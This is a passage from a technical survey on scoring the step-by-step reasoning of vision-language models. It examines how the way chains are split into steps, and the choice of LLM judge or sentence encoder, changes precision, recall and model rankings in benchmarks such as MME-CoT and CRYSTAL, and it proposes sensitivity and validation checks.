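| Steps in a different order | Lose less than 30% in the ordered version | Crossed pairs are impossible; the judge ignores order | No effect |

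For a large benchmark, encoding sentences is much cheaper than using a GPT-4o judge. CRYSTAL's 20 models each wrote chains for 6,372 questions, or 127,440 chains in total. Scoring them with the two MME-CoT prompts would take about 255,000 calls to GPT-4o, and changing the judge would require rescoring every chain. An evaluator can run an encoder on their own hardware, and it always returns the same vectors for the same text. The resulting scores are repeatable but can still be wrong, and they would change with a different encoder or threshold.

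An encoder can match steps that are worded differently, and the low threshold of 0.35 allows even looser matches. But it processes each step on its own, without the question or the rest of the chain. If a model has defined x as the length of DE, a judge can recognise that "x = 9" states the same result as "DE is 9", while the encoder has only the two short strings to compare. A judge can also accept a reference step that follows from what the model wrote, which matters most for models that compress several steps into one sentence.

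CRYSTAL's similarity score needs at least a separate check of the numbers for charts and calculations, where one wrong value changes the answer. A program could extract the values from each matched pair and flag the pairs whose values disagree, so a judge would have to read only those.

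## How splitting a chain into steps changes the score

Key-step scores are based on step counts, so they depend on where one step ends and the next begins. Two evaluators who agree on every fact in a chain can still give it different scores if they divide the text differently.

### The arithmetic of precision

Suppose a chain has five scored steps, four right and one wrong, so its precision is 4/5 = 0.80. If the evaluator splits each right step into three and leaves the wrong one whole, 12 of 13 steps are right and precision is 0.92. With recall fixed at 0.50, F1 rises from 0.62 to 0.65, although the chain's text is the same.

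More generally, suppose a chain has c right steps and w wrong ones. If the evaluator splits each right step into a parts and each wrong step into b parts that are all wrong, the new precision is

$$P' = \frac{ac}{ac + bw}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{P'}{1-P'} = \frac{a}{b} \times \frac{P}{1-P}$$

If the evaluator splits each right step into *a* pieces and each wrong step into *b*, the ratio of right to wrong steps changes by a factor of *a*/*b*, for example from 4:1 to 12:1 when *a* is three times *b*. If *a* equals *b*, precision stays at 0.80 however fine the split. Precision changes when right and wrong passages are split at different rates, which happens easily. A correct calculation may take six lines of algebra, while the misreading of the diagram that spoils the solution takes half a sentence.

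A wrong step is also rarely wrong in every part. In the triangle problem, "BC is 15, AB is 45 and EF is 4" contains two correct lengths and one error, so splitting it turns one wrong step into two right steps and one wrong one. If the chain has four other steps, all right, its score rises from 4/5 (0.80) to 6/7 (0.86).

Merging has the opposite effect. If the evaluator joins the wrong step to a right one, the joint step contains an error and a strict judge rejects it. In a chain of n steps, w of them wrong, precision falls by

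$$\frac{c}{n} - \frac{c-1}{n-1} = \frac{w}{n(n-1)}$$

which takes the original chain from 0.80 to 0.75. A lenient judge might accept the joint step because half of it is right, and precision would then be 4/4. Coarse splits produce more of these mixed steps, so they make the score depend more on how strict the judge is.

When recall is low, changes in precision have less effect on F1. With a recall of 0.50, F1 can't exceed 0.67 even if precision reaches 1. But small changes are enough to reorder models with close scores. In MME-CoT, Kimi k1.5 leads GPT-4o by 0.2 points of F1, and GPT-4o would tie if its precision rose from 85.4 to about 86.0. If the averages came from one long chain, splitting GPT-4o's correct steps about 5% more finely than its wrong ones would produce that rise.

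An evaluator can reduce the problem by weighting each step by its number of words. If four of five 20-word steps are correct, they make up 80 of the 100 words however finely the evaluator divides them. This doesn't help with merged steps, and it gives more weight to wordy passages.

### Recall depends on the matching rule

When a judge searches the whole response for each reference step, as in MME-CoT, splitting the response doesn't change recall. Under one-to-one matching, as in CRYSTAL, a sentence that covers two reference steps can match only one of them, so splitting it can raise recall.

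Suppose the reference for the triangle problem has four steps: the three lengths, the similarity of the triangles, the proportion and the result. A model writes two sentences. The first gives the lengths and says that the triangles are similar, and the second sets up the proportion and finds that DE is 9. Assuming the encoder recognises every real correspondence, the scores are:

| Split | Steps | Matched pairs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
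|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| One reference step's content per step | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Each of those cut in half | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Recall doubles from the first row to the second, even though a judge searching the whole response would find all four reference steps in every row. Under one-to-one matching, F1 is highest when the chain is divided as finely as the reference list. Splitting it further lowers precision because the extra steps have no reference steps left to match.

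It is possible to work out when a split pays. If it adds k steps to the chain and j new matches, F1 rises whenever

$$\frac{j}{k} > \frac{F1}{2}$$

where F1 is the score before the split. Since F1 is at most 1, a split always helps if more than half of the added steps find a partner. In CRYSTAL the tested model writes its own list of steps, so it partly controls its own recall ceiling. A model that puts one claim on each line has an advantage over one that writes the same content in compact sentences.

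Dividing the reference list differently also changes recall, even with a judge. In the triangle problem, one of the four reference steps that QVQ-72B matched contains all three known lengths. If the annotators had listed each length separately, QVQ would have matched six of seven steps instead of four of five, and its recall would have been 0.86 instead of 0.80.

### Repeated, background and missing steps

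Jiang and colleagues' MME-CoT prompt forbids duplicate steps, but GPT-4o's list for QVQ's solution contains several. The list includes the length of EF three times, the ratio of the sides twice and the result 9 three times (as x, as DE and as option D). Counting each of these once would leave 14 scored steps instead of 19. If the one rejected step is still among them, precision would be 13/14 = 0.93 instead of 18/19 = 0.95.

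The difference is small because QVQ's final answer is right. Suppose a chain has six right steps and then states a wrong answer in three ways. Its precision is 6/9 = 0.67 if the judge counts every statement, but 6/7 = 0.86 if it counts the answer once. Repeating the final answer gives it more weight, whether it is right or wrong.

Precision excludes steps labelled as background. For the question about which of two dishes is healthier, GPT-4o divided Qwen2-VL-7B's response into 12 steps and labelled six as background. Five of these were statements about nutrition, for example that yogurt is a good source of protein. GPT-4o accepted five of the six remaining steps, so precision was 5/6 = 0.83. If it had treated the nutrition statements as inferences and accepted them, precision would have been 10/11 = 0.91.

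QVQ's longer response to the same question also discusses nutrients item by item, but GPT-4o's list of steps omits these remarks, even though the prompt forbids omissions. The list has only six steps, half as many as the one for Qwen2-VL-7B. One step describes the first dish and its surroundings, naming eight things, from bananas to a mug of coffee.

If GPT-4o had rejected QVQ's mistaken claim that the second dish is potatoes, precision would have been 4/5 instead of 5/5. Splitting the description of the first dish into eight accepted steps would then have raised precision to 11/12. Visual descriptions are especially prone to such splitting, because a model can name a dozen objects in one sentence.

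The background label can vary between responses. In the triangle problem, GPT-4o labelled the three known lengths as background in Qwen2-VL-7B's response but scored the same lengths as visual steps in QVQ's.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) compared a simple rule with a language model for deciding which sentences in a text-only reasoning chain count as steps. The two methods gave the same label to 91.5% of sentences. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when two sets of labels are identical, was 0.80. That is good agreement, but the methods still differed on about one sentence in twelve.

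MME-CoT also instructs GPT-4o to turn highly repetitive passages into a single step. This matters for models such as Mulberry, which can get stuck repeating words. Suppose a chain has four right steps and then repeats one false sentence 20 times. Precision is 4/5 = 0.80 if GPT-4o merges the repetitions and 4/24 = 0.17 if it doesn't. If the repeated sentence is true and one of the other four steps is wrong, merging lowers precision from 23/24 = 0.96 to 4/5 = 0.80. Merging seems better in both cases, but the prompt doesn't define "highly repetitive", so GPT-4o could apply the rule to one model's restatements and not to another's.

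The limit of 40 steps can raise or lower precision for models that reason at length, because the prompt doesn't specify which steps to leave out. Suppose GPT-4o keeps the first 39 of 60 scored steps and the last one. If the chain has six errors, all in the dropped steps, precision rises from 54/60 = 0.90 to 40/40 = 1.00. If it instead has 12 errors, all from false starts in the first 39 steps, precision falls from 48/60 = 0.80 to 28/40 = 0.70. Recall doesn't change because the recall prompt has no such limit.

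### Ways to split a chain

Researchers have not settled on a definition of a reasoning step. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, reviewed the methods in use and found blank lines to be the most common. The main options are:

| Method | What sets the boundaries | Same result every time? | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | The tested model's formatting | Yes | Cuts up a calculation, or leaves a whole solution as one step |
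| Sentences | Punctuation | Yes | Spreads one inference over several steps |
| A language model | A prompt, such as one conclusion per step | Not guaranteed | Drops, merges or rewrites text |
| Requested numbers or markers | The tested model, following an instruction | Yes, for a given response | The model ignores the format or changes how it reasons |

Blank lines often coincide with a change of topic. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends using them as step boundaries by pointing to PRM800K, a large set of mathematical solutions with human ratings for each step, where line breaks tend to fall between subgoals. But it notes that few studies have tested this way of splitting.

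Splitting a chain by its formatting has an obvious weakness, because models format their text differently. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) traces this to the examples used in training, which can make one model's steps larger than another's. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, add that blank lines can fall in the middle of program code, a derivation or a list of cases. Their own rule splits the text only where the punctuation that ends a sentence is followed by a blank line. This keeps many equations together, but if a model uses only single line breaks, its whole chain would still count as one step.

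Sentence splitting doesn't depend on blank lines, but a mathematical step often takes several sentences. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) first tried a sentence rule, then switched to GLM-4.5-Air, an open language model, to get more sensible groups, with instructions to keep the original wording and skip nothing. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model, which follows the chain's own numbering or paragraphs if there are any and otherwise cuts at each inference. This is sensible for reading a chain, but two models can get different step counts for the same argument because only one numbered its points.

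An evaluator can also ask the tested model to mark its steps, which makes the boundaries easy to find as long as the model complies. Belkhiter and colleagues consider this unreliable because models may make mistakes with markers they weren't trained to produce. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that looks for numbered step headings. If a response has no valid heading, it gets no credit for its reasoning, however good the reasoning is.

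*ProcessThinker* (2026), a system for images and video, deals with this by first training the model on chains with a tag around each step. A larger model creates these by rewriting existing chains, then filters out rewrites that omit or duplicate steps or change the meaning. The developers kept the best 19,000 of about 165,000 examples. The need for such a filter suggests that a language model can't be relied on to divide a chain without altering it.

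Most work on multimodal chains adopts one splitting rule without comparing alternatives. *PDCR* (2026), another training method for vision-language models, splits at line breaks or sentences because this is simple and keeps its results comparable with earlier work. It then automatically labels each step as visual or textual, and 76.2% of its labels agree with human annotation. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from steps that both describe the image and draw a conclusion, which a finer split could separate. Testing the same labeling method on two different splits would show how much of the disagreement depends on the split.

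### Experiments with different splits

The most direct experiment comes from text-only mathematics. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *StepMathAgent*, collected 1,000 solutions by five language models to 200 problems. Six annotators divided each solution into the smallest meaningful steps and marked each one. GPT-4o then divided the solutions into about 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 steps and scored them. As the number of steps increased, the average score first moved towards the human average and then away from it.

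Yang and colleagues conclude that very fine steps are harder for a language model to judge. This is plausible, since a fragment such as "so x = 9" is hard to check without the lines before it. But the score's calculation also depends on the number of steps, so changing that number could change the average even if GPT-4o judged every claim equally well.

A matching average is also weak evidence of agreement, because scores that are too high on some solutions can cancel out scores that are too low on others. In the main experiment, where GPT-4o chose the number of steps itself, the average was 66.2 out of 100, close to the human average of 64.8, but the correlation with human scores on individual solutions was only 0.51. When GPT-4o read each solution and gave it an overall score, its average was further off, at 73.4, but the correlation was higher, at 0.70. The experiment with 4 to 12 steps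 therefore doesn't show that any particular number of steps is best, even for these problems.

The scoring formula in StepMathAgent shows how splitting can hide an error completely. For a calculation, the steps before the answer count for 6 points and the answer for 4, and the total is rounded to a whole number. Take a solution with a right answer, four right steps and one wrong one:

$$6 \times \frac{4}{5} + 4 = 8.8 \rightarrow 9, \qquad 6 \times \frac{12}{13} + 4 \approx 9.5 \rightarrow 10$$

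After the evaluator splits each right step into three, the solution gets full marks despite the error.

StepMathAgent also gives no credit to a step that is correct in itself but relies on an earlier mistake. The score therefore depends on how the evaluator splits the part after the mistake, too. A proof with four right steps, one wrong step and three steps that depend on the wrong one gets 4/8 of the marks. If the evaluator splits each dependent step in two, the same proof gets 4/11.

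Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, found that the same splitting rule can affect models very differently. The study reproduced a method that interrupts a chain after each step, has the model finish it five times, and measures how much the answers vary. It tested four open models on two sets of text-only mathematics problems. Cochran split chains at blank lines and excluded those in which fewer than two steps yielded a usable answer.

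The rule excluded none of the chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but it excluded 185 of 1,319 (14.0%) from Mistral-7B on one set of problems. This happened because the prompt told the models to put each step on its own line, while the splitting program looked for a blank line between steps. Mistral often put steps on separate lines without blank lines between them, so the program counted the whole solution as one step. Cochran traced 14 excluded chains from a smaller run, and all of them had at least two steps when split at every line break.

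Splitting at every line break also gave very different step counts for the chains that remained. The median rose from 2 to 8 for Mistral and from 7 to 25 for Qwen2.5-7B. Cochran didn't score the steps for correctness, but it is easy to work out what such a difference would do to precision. Suppose each model writes a chain of median length with exactly one wrong step:

| Model | Precision, blank lines | Precision, every line break |
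|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1/2 = 0.50 | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6/7 = 0.86 | 24/25 = 0.96 |

Qwen leads by 0.36 in one column and by less than 0.09 in the other, although each model made one mistake.

Cochran also limited each chain to eight steps to save computing time, merging everything after the seventh boundary into the last step. On the harder problems, roughly half of Qwen's chains reached this limit. The original plan included a comparison of splitting rules, but Cochran has not run it, so it is unclear how much the study's main results depend on which rule is used.

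Broader patterns in chains can stay much the same when the chains are split differently. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) labelled the steps in long mathematical chains by function, such as planning, deduction or checking. In the full study, which split chains at blank lines, 82.2% of the steps had only one function. When they split 100 chains by sentence instead, the average number of steps per chain rose from 111.7 to 182.3, but the main patterns changed little. This is reassuring for general claims about what reasoning models do, but less so for precision, where one step can decide the score of a short chain.

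*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports a similar result with three splitting methods. It examines a way of choosing training examples by how natural they are to a model. The chosen and rejected examples had different distributions of step lengths under all three methods. The difference was clearest when the researchers split at full stops, so a single method would have shown the direction of the difference correctly but left its size uncertain.

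### Do model-made splits repeat?

A rule splits a chain in the same places every time, but a language model may not. Wang and colleagues chose a rule partly because, they say, language models divide long chains differently from one run to the next, but they don't report how large the differences are. MathFlow's developers ran MathVerse's whole procedure repeatedly, so the variation they found could come from how the chain was split or how the steps were marked.

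Belkhiter and colleagues measured how consistently models label steps when the step boundaries are fixed. In each of five runs, GPT-4o-mini sorted the same 1,000 steps into types such as recalling a definition or verifying a result. Agreement between the runs was 0.78 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels. GPT-4o reached 0.80, but the open model Mixtral-8x22B reached only 0.59. Agreement between the usual labels of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o was 0.60, so switching between these two models changed the labels more than rerunning either one.

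These figures suggest that a judge that both divides and labels a chain, as GPT-4o does in MME-CoT, will vary in at least its labels. They don't directly measure variation in the boundaries. An evaluator could measure that by splitting the same responses several times and counting how often each boundary reappears.

### What factuality scoring has learned about splitting

Researchers who check long texts for factual errors face the same problem. FActScore, a widely used measure, divides a text into short claims and reports the share that a reference source supports, which is a form of precision. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) tested several ways of dividing the text and found that the choice changes the score. It also warns that a method that produces higher scores isn't necessarily better at dividing texts. This follows from the arithmetic above, because a method can raise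 the score just by splitting true statements into more claims.

Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*, compared units ranging from whole documents to parts of sentences. They also found that the smallest units were not always the most accurate. This resembles the pattern in StepMathAgent, although the task is different and the checking model had been trained on whole sentences.

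Two ideas from this work would transfer well to reasoning chains. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* recommends removing any claim that the original text doesn't support, so that the writer isn't blamed for what the splitting model made up. *DecMetrics* (2025) adds the reverse test, which estimates whether the claims together still imply the original. Such a test on MME-CoT could have flagged QVQ's missing remarks about nutrition.

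Reasoning chains must be split more carefully than biographies or summaries because their steps depend on each other. In "Therefore the ratio is 1/5", the ratio may be correct even though it doesn't follow from the line before. If the split drops "therefore", the extracted step no longer shows that error.

### A sensitivity check

Before relying on a ranking, an evaluator can rescore a sample of the responses under two or three splits. About 100 questions would be a reasonable start, with the same questions for every model. Useful splits to compare are by sentence, by blank line and by claim, with a language model dividing the response into one claim per step, because these fail in different ways. The responses, the reference steps and the judge should stay the same.

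The effect of splitting on the score is hard to test in MME-CoT because GPT-4o divides the response and judges the steps in a single prompt. The prompt also contains the correct answer and the reference steps, so GPT-4o may divide the response to fit the reference. To test the effect, one model should divide the response without seeing the reference, and the judge should then receive the finished list of steps. Salimi and colleagues already separate the two tasks this way. If the splitting model has to copy the original wording, a simple program can rejoin the steps and detect any lost or altered text.

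For each model and split, the evaluator should report the median number of scored steps, the share of chains with fewer than two steps, the share that reach any step limit, and the precision, recall and F1. The evaluator needs to compute recall only once if the judge searches the whole response, but must recompute it for each split under one-to-one matching. Running the language model's split three to five times would also show whether two splitting methods differ more than two runs of the same method do.

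Here is an invented example with two models, each with a recall of 0.50 and one wrong step in a typical chain:

| Model | Split | Scored steps | Precision | F1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blank lines | 5 | 0.80 | 0.615 | 2 |
| B | Blank lines | 7 | 0.86 | 0.632 | 1 |
| A | Sentences | 13 | 0.92 | 0.649 | 1 |
| B | Sentences | 9 | 0.89 | 0.640 | 2 |

The models change rank because model A's paragraphs contain more sentences than model B's, so model A gains more from the finer split. An evaluator who reported only one of the two splits would name a winner, but the two results together support only a tie. A ranking is more reliable if the same model leads under every split, although the size of its lead may still depend on the splitting method. If one model's step count changes far more than the others', as Mistral's could in a setup like Cochran's, the evaluator should check how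 that model formats its responses before comparing scores.

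## Testing whether the judge or matcher is right

Even with a fixed set of steps, the judge can accept a false step or reject a true one. On an MME-CoT question about which of two dishes is healthier, the judge, GPT-4o, seems to have made such an error when it accepted QVQ-72B's claim that the second dish is roasted potatoes, although the reference describes it as chicken.

GPT-4o could have detected the conflict without the picture, because Jiang and colleagues gave it the reference steps. Two of QVQ's inferences also compare the first dish with the potatoes. Rejecting them along with the description would have lowered precision from 5/5 to 2/5. But GPT-4o could have accepted the two inferences as direct matches, since the first dish is also the healthier one in the reference.

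Qwen2-VL-7B described the same dish as fried food, possibly pancakes or waffles. GPT-4o rejected one of Qwen2-VL-7B's six scored steps, probably this one. If so, GPT-4o penalised one wrong description of the dish and accepted another.

### What a judge can check without the image

MME-CoT's printed prompts contain only text. Jiang and colleagues explain in their code repository how to run the precision and recall scripts, but not whether the scripts attach the image. Anyone who reuses the scripts should check this first.

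A judge without the image can still check arithmetic and whether a conclusion follows from its premises. It can compare a visual step with the annotators' descriptions, but it can't tell whether those descriptions are right. If the second dish really were potatoes, a judge that followed the prompt would mark the correct answer wrong. It also can't confirm details that the annotators left out, such as a glass of iced tea near the first dish.

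A judge that receives the image can still misread it, as GPT-4V did with MathVerse's function graphs. Annotators added written notes for all 534 function problems, so the judge relies less on its own reading of the graphs and more on what the annotators chose to write down.

### CRYSTAL's human check

Barrios and Jin tested CRYSTAL's sentence encoder against a human annotator. They took 100 pairs, each with one reference step and one step from the output of GPT-5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B or Llama 3.2-11B. The encoder's similarity score was above 0.50 for about a third of the pairs, between 0.20 and 0.50 for another third, and below 0.20 for the rest. The annotator decided whether the two steps in each pair meant the same thing, without seeing the encoder's score or decision.

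They agreed on 84 pairs:

| Similarity | Pairs | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| 0.20 to 0.35 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.35 to 0.50 | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| 0.70 and above | 9 | 8 | 1 |

If CRYSTAL's threshold of 0.35 is the only criterion for a match, the encoder accepts all 53 pairs in the last three rows. The 16 disagreements in those rows are then all pairs that the annotator rejected, so 30% of the accepted pairs are false matches.

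Cohen's kappa adjusts the 84% for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the encoder and the annotator each kept their own rate of accepting pairs but chose the pairs at random. The encoder accepts 53 pairs and the annotator 37, so

$$p_e = 0.53 \times 0.37 + 0.47 \times 0.63 \approx 0.49, \qquad \kappa \approx 0.68$$

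But Barrios and Jin report a kappa of 0.534 and describe the 16 disagreements as nine false matches and seven missed ones. That kappa is correct if the encoder accepted only 23 pairs, 14 of them correctly. It would then have rejected 30 pairs above the threshold. The seven missed pairs had an average similarity of 0.511, so the threshold of 0.35 can't have excluded them all. One-to-one matching might explain these rejections, because it can reject a pair when either step matches another step more closely, or the study may have used a higher threshold.

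On this account, the annotator rejected 9 of the 23 pairs the encoder accepted, or 39%. On either account, at least three in ten of the encoder's matches in this sample were wrong. In one false match, the encoder paired a plan to use the Pythagorean theorem to find BC with a note that AB is √6. One pair it missed was "Fiji" and "Viti Levu and Vanua Levu", the country's two main islands.

In Barrios and Jin's test, the annotator found no matches among 47 pairs below the encoder's threshold, so the threshold is probably not too high. Even with no misses in 47 pairs, the true rate of misses among such pairs could be as high as about 6%. They also emphasise that the encoder made no false matches below the threshold, but this is true by definition because it never accepts a pair there.

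Raising the threshold wouldn't help much either. If the threshold alone decides, the same 100 pairs give these results:

| Threshold | Accepted pairs | False matches | True matches lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 53 | 16 (30%) | 0 of 37 |
| 0.50 | 34 | 10 (29%) | 13 of 37 |
| 0.70 | 9 | 1 (11%) | 29 of 37 |

A threshold of 0.50 loses a third of the true matches and leaves the share of false ones almost unchanged. A threshold of 0.70 removes most of the false matches but also more than three quarters of the true ones.

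Barrios and Jin expect higher agreement in normal use, because they deliberately included many borderline pairs. They are probably right, but high overall agreement is weak evidence that the score is accurate. A chain of six steps and a list of twelve reference steps form 72 possible pairs, of which at most six can match. If the encoder makes six matches, three of them false, and is right about the other 66 pairs, agreement is 69/72, or 96%, even though half of the matches that determine the score are wrong.

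They also call the range from 0.35 to 0.70 ambiguous and say that reasonable annotators could disagree there. The study had only one annotator, so it can't show how often annotators would disagree.

### Stable rankings and correct matches

Barrios and Jin also compared four sentence encoders at five thresholds between 0.30 and 0.50, using five models. The encoder they chose, all-distilroberta-v1, gave an average F1 of 0.520, and the others gave 0.471 to 0.479. Changing the threshold moved the scores by only two or three points. The models ranked in the same order in all 20 combinations of encoder and threshold. Barrios and Jin treat this as indirect evidence that the matching agrees with people, because they argue that unreliable matching would produce contradictory rankings.

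Agreement among the four encoders doesn't show that their matches are correct, because they can share the same errors. If all four score "DE is 6" and "DE is 9" as nearly identical, they will all accept the same false match. A higher F1 isn't evidence of better matching either, since an encoder can raise F1 by accepting more false pairs.

A ranking can even be stable when the matcher ignores meaning altogether. Suppose it pairs steps at random until either the chain or the reference list runs out. F1 then depends only on the number of steps. The table estimates this for six CRYSTAL models from their average chain lengths and the average reference list of 11.6 steps:

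| Model | Steps per chain | Published F1 | F1 if everything matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 7.57 | 0.773 | 0.79 |
| Gemma3-4B | 5.72 | 0.618 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 | 5.29 | 0.612 | 0.63 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 3.94 | 0.512 | 0.51 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 3.75 | 0.432 | 0.49 |
| MiniCPM-v2.6-8B | 1.31 | 0.215 | 0.20 |

The order is the same in both columns. Any encoder that accepts most pairs will reproduce it, whether or not the pairs belong together.

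### Human checks in the other benchmarks

For StepSTEM, three experts scored the reasoning of four models on 20 problems. Each score was the fraction of reference steps the model covered correctly, in order, before the first gap. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* plots these scores beside StepSTEM's automatic ones and reports good qualitative agreement, because the curves mostly rise and fall together. It describes the variation among the experts as moderate. Both claims would be easier to assess if the paper had reported a correlation between the expert and automatic scores and an agreement rate among the experts.

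The experts' score also measures something different from the score given by StepSTEM's judge. If a model misses the first of seven reference steps but covers the other six, the experts' rule gives it 0, while the judge can give it 6/7. The two score curves can still rise and fall together if some problems are easier than others, even when many individual matches are wrong.

The MME-CoT preprint reports no comparison between GPT-4o's verdicts and human ones. Jiang and colleagues did examine 200 of QVQ's responses, but they did so to classify errors in the model's reflection, such as repeating itself or abandoning a correct conclusion. The human work in MME-CoT therefore supports the reference steps more than the verdicts based on them.

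M3CoTBench's main text also doesn't compare the judges' verdicts with those of its medical experts. The correlation between F1 and accuracy in VCR-Bench can't replace checking individual verdicts, because a judge that has the correct answer can create that correlation by marking chains more leniently when they reach that answer.

### How much the choice of judge matters

A text-only experiment in Wang and colleagues' *Reasoning Jury* gives an idea of how much judges differ. It tested language models as judges on Hard2Verify, which contains 200 solutions to advanced competition problems. People had already divided the solutions into steps and marked the errors, so every judge worked with the same split. Solutions averaged about nine steps, of which about four were wrong.

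The score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps that the judge rejects and the share of right steps that it accepts.

| Judge | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 69.4 |

The score depended much more on the judge than on the prompt. Changing the judge moved it by up to 14.5 points. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with the simpler prompt published with Hard2Verify, only 1.4 points more than with Wang and colleagues' prompt.

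Opus 4.6 caught only 62.5% of the wrong steps. Its balanced F1 implies that it accepted about 90% of the right ones. If P is the true precision of a set of chains, r the share of wrong steps rejected and s the share of right steps accepted, the measured precision is

$$P_{\text{measured}} = sP + (1 - r)(1 - P)$$

With Opus's rates, a true precision of 0.50 is measured as 0.64, 0.80 stays at about 0.80, and 0.95 drops to 0.87. The judge's errors therefore raise the scores of weak models and lower those of strong ones. They shrink the difference between any two models by the factor r + s − 1, which is about 0.53 here, so a real lead of ten points would appear as about five.

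The judge's errors don't change the order of the models as long as its error rates are the same for all of them. If the rates differ, the judge can make equally precise models look different. Suppose two models both have a true precision of 0.80, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct steps from each. If it catches 80% of one model's errors and 60% of the other's, their measured precisions are 0.76 and 0.80.

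These rates may not carry over to visual reasoning. The judges in this experiment had no reference solution, which should make wrong inferences harder to catch than in MME-CoT. They also didn't have to interpret any images.

Using several judges can help. Wang and colleagues ran three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b and either had them debate their findings or had another judge combine the findings. A single copy did worse than Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the group beat those models by up to 12 points. Running the group cost 8% to 16% as much as running Opus. Across their experiments, combining judges helped mainly by catching errors that a single judge missed.

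### Repeated runs and related models

A judge model can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. StepSTEM sets its judge's temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, and M3CoTBench uses 0.1. A low temperature makes verdicts more repeatable but not more accurate. For example, a judge could mistakenly accept potatoes as chicken in five out of five runs.

A judge may also favour models from its own family, whose wording and mistakes resemble its own. In MME-CoT, GPT-4o gave its own chains a lower precision than Kimi k1.5's, which rules out a bias strong enough to put GPT-4o first but not a weaker one.

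For M3CoTBench, Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B as judges. Using judges from three companies could reduce bias towards any one company's models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped draft the reference steps and had the highest F1, so its result needs a separate check. Llama 3.3 accepts only text, so it can't check a scan.

StepSTEM's judge is a Qwen model, and three of the tested models are larger Qwen models. The judge doesn't obviously favour them, since it scores Claude Opus 4.6 higher than any of them. The human study can't show whether there is a smaller bias, because none of its four models was a Qwen model. To measure favouritism, an evaluator needs human labels for steps from related and unrelated models, to compare how often the judge wrongly accepts steps from each group.

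### A validation procedure

An evaluator can test a judge on a few hundred decisions. For precision, a reasonable sample is 100 accepted visual steps, 100 rejected visual steps, and the same numbers of inference steps. With 100 decisions, a measured error rate of 10% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and halving that margin takes 400 decisions. The sample should preferably include no more than two steps from each response, because errors in the same response often have the same cause.

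According to Jiang and colleagues' instructions, MME-CoT's scripts save the results for each question in a separate file, so an evaluator can draw the sample from finished runs.

Two annotators should label every sampled step independently. They need the image, the question and the rest of the chain, but shouldn't see the judge's verdict. A third person can settle their disagreements. The evaluator should publish how often the two annotators agreed, because a judge can't be expected to match people more closely than they match each other.

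Visual and inference steps need separate error rates, because a judge without the image may be reliable on algebra and poor on descriptions, and a combined rate would hide this. The evaluator also has to weight the results by how common each verdict is. Suppose a judge accepts 900 of 1,000 visual steps, and annotators find that it was wrong on 10 of 100 sampled accepted steps and on 30 of the 100 rejected steps. That suggests about 90 wrong acceptances and 30 wrong rejections. The corrected precision is (900 − 90 + 30)/1,000 = 0.84, instead of the measured 0.90.

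Recall needs a separate sample. The evaluator draws equal numbers of reference steps that the judge marked as matched and unmatched, and annotators decide whether the response contains each step. The same test works for an encoder if the annotators label the pairs it counted.

A random sample may contain few of the errors that matter most, so the evaluator should also alter some correct steps on purpose:

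| Test step | What it tests | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "DE is 6" instead of "DE is 9" | A changed number | Reject |
| "The triangles are not similar" | A negation | Reject |
| "DE/AB = BC/EF" | Swapped terms | Reject |
| "The second dish is potatoes" instead of "chicken" | A changed object | Reject |
| A false claim about something the reference doesn't describe | Use of the image | Reject |
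| "DE measures nine units" | Different wording | Accept |

About 50 examples of each kind would be enough to expose a serious weakness. The reworded steps are necessary because a judge that rejected everything would pass all the other tests. For an encoder, the evaluator can count how many altered steps still score above the matching threshold.

If the judge receives images, the evaluator can also swap the image for an unrelated one and leave the text unchanged. The judge's verdicts on many visual steps should then change. If they don't, the judge is relying on the reference text, and its visual precision measures agreement with the annotators' descriptions.

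## What a high or low score says about the reasoning

Even if a judge never makes a mistake, its scores still need interpreting. Here is a made-up question about a garden plan. The garden is 8 m by 5 m, with a square pond in one corner whose sides are 2 m long. Grass costs €3 per square metre, and the question is how much it costs to cover everything except the pond. The reference has six steps:

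1. The garden measures 8 m by 5 m.
2. The pond measures 2 m by 2 m.
3. The garden's area is 40 m².
4. The pond's area is 4 m².
5. The grass covers 36 m².
6. The grass costs €108.

Three models answer it:

- Chain A is short and right. It states only that the grass covers 36 m² and costs €108.
- Chain B is long and padded. It contains all six reference steps and ten remarks about other things on the plan, such as a compass arrow and a bench. Nine of the remarks are true, but the bench is the wrong colour.
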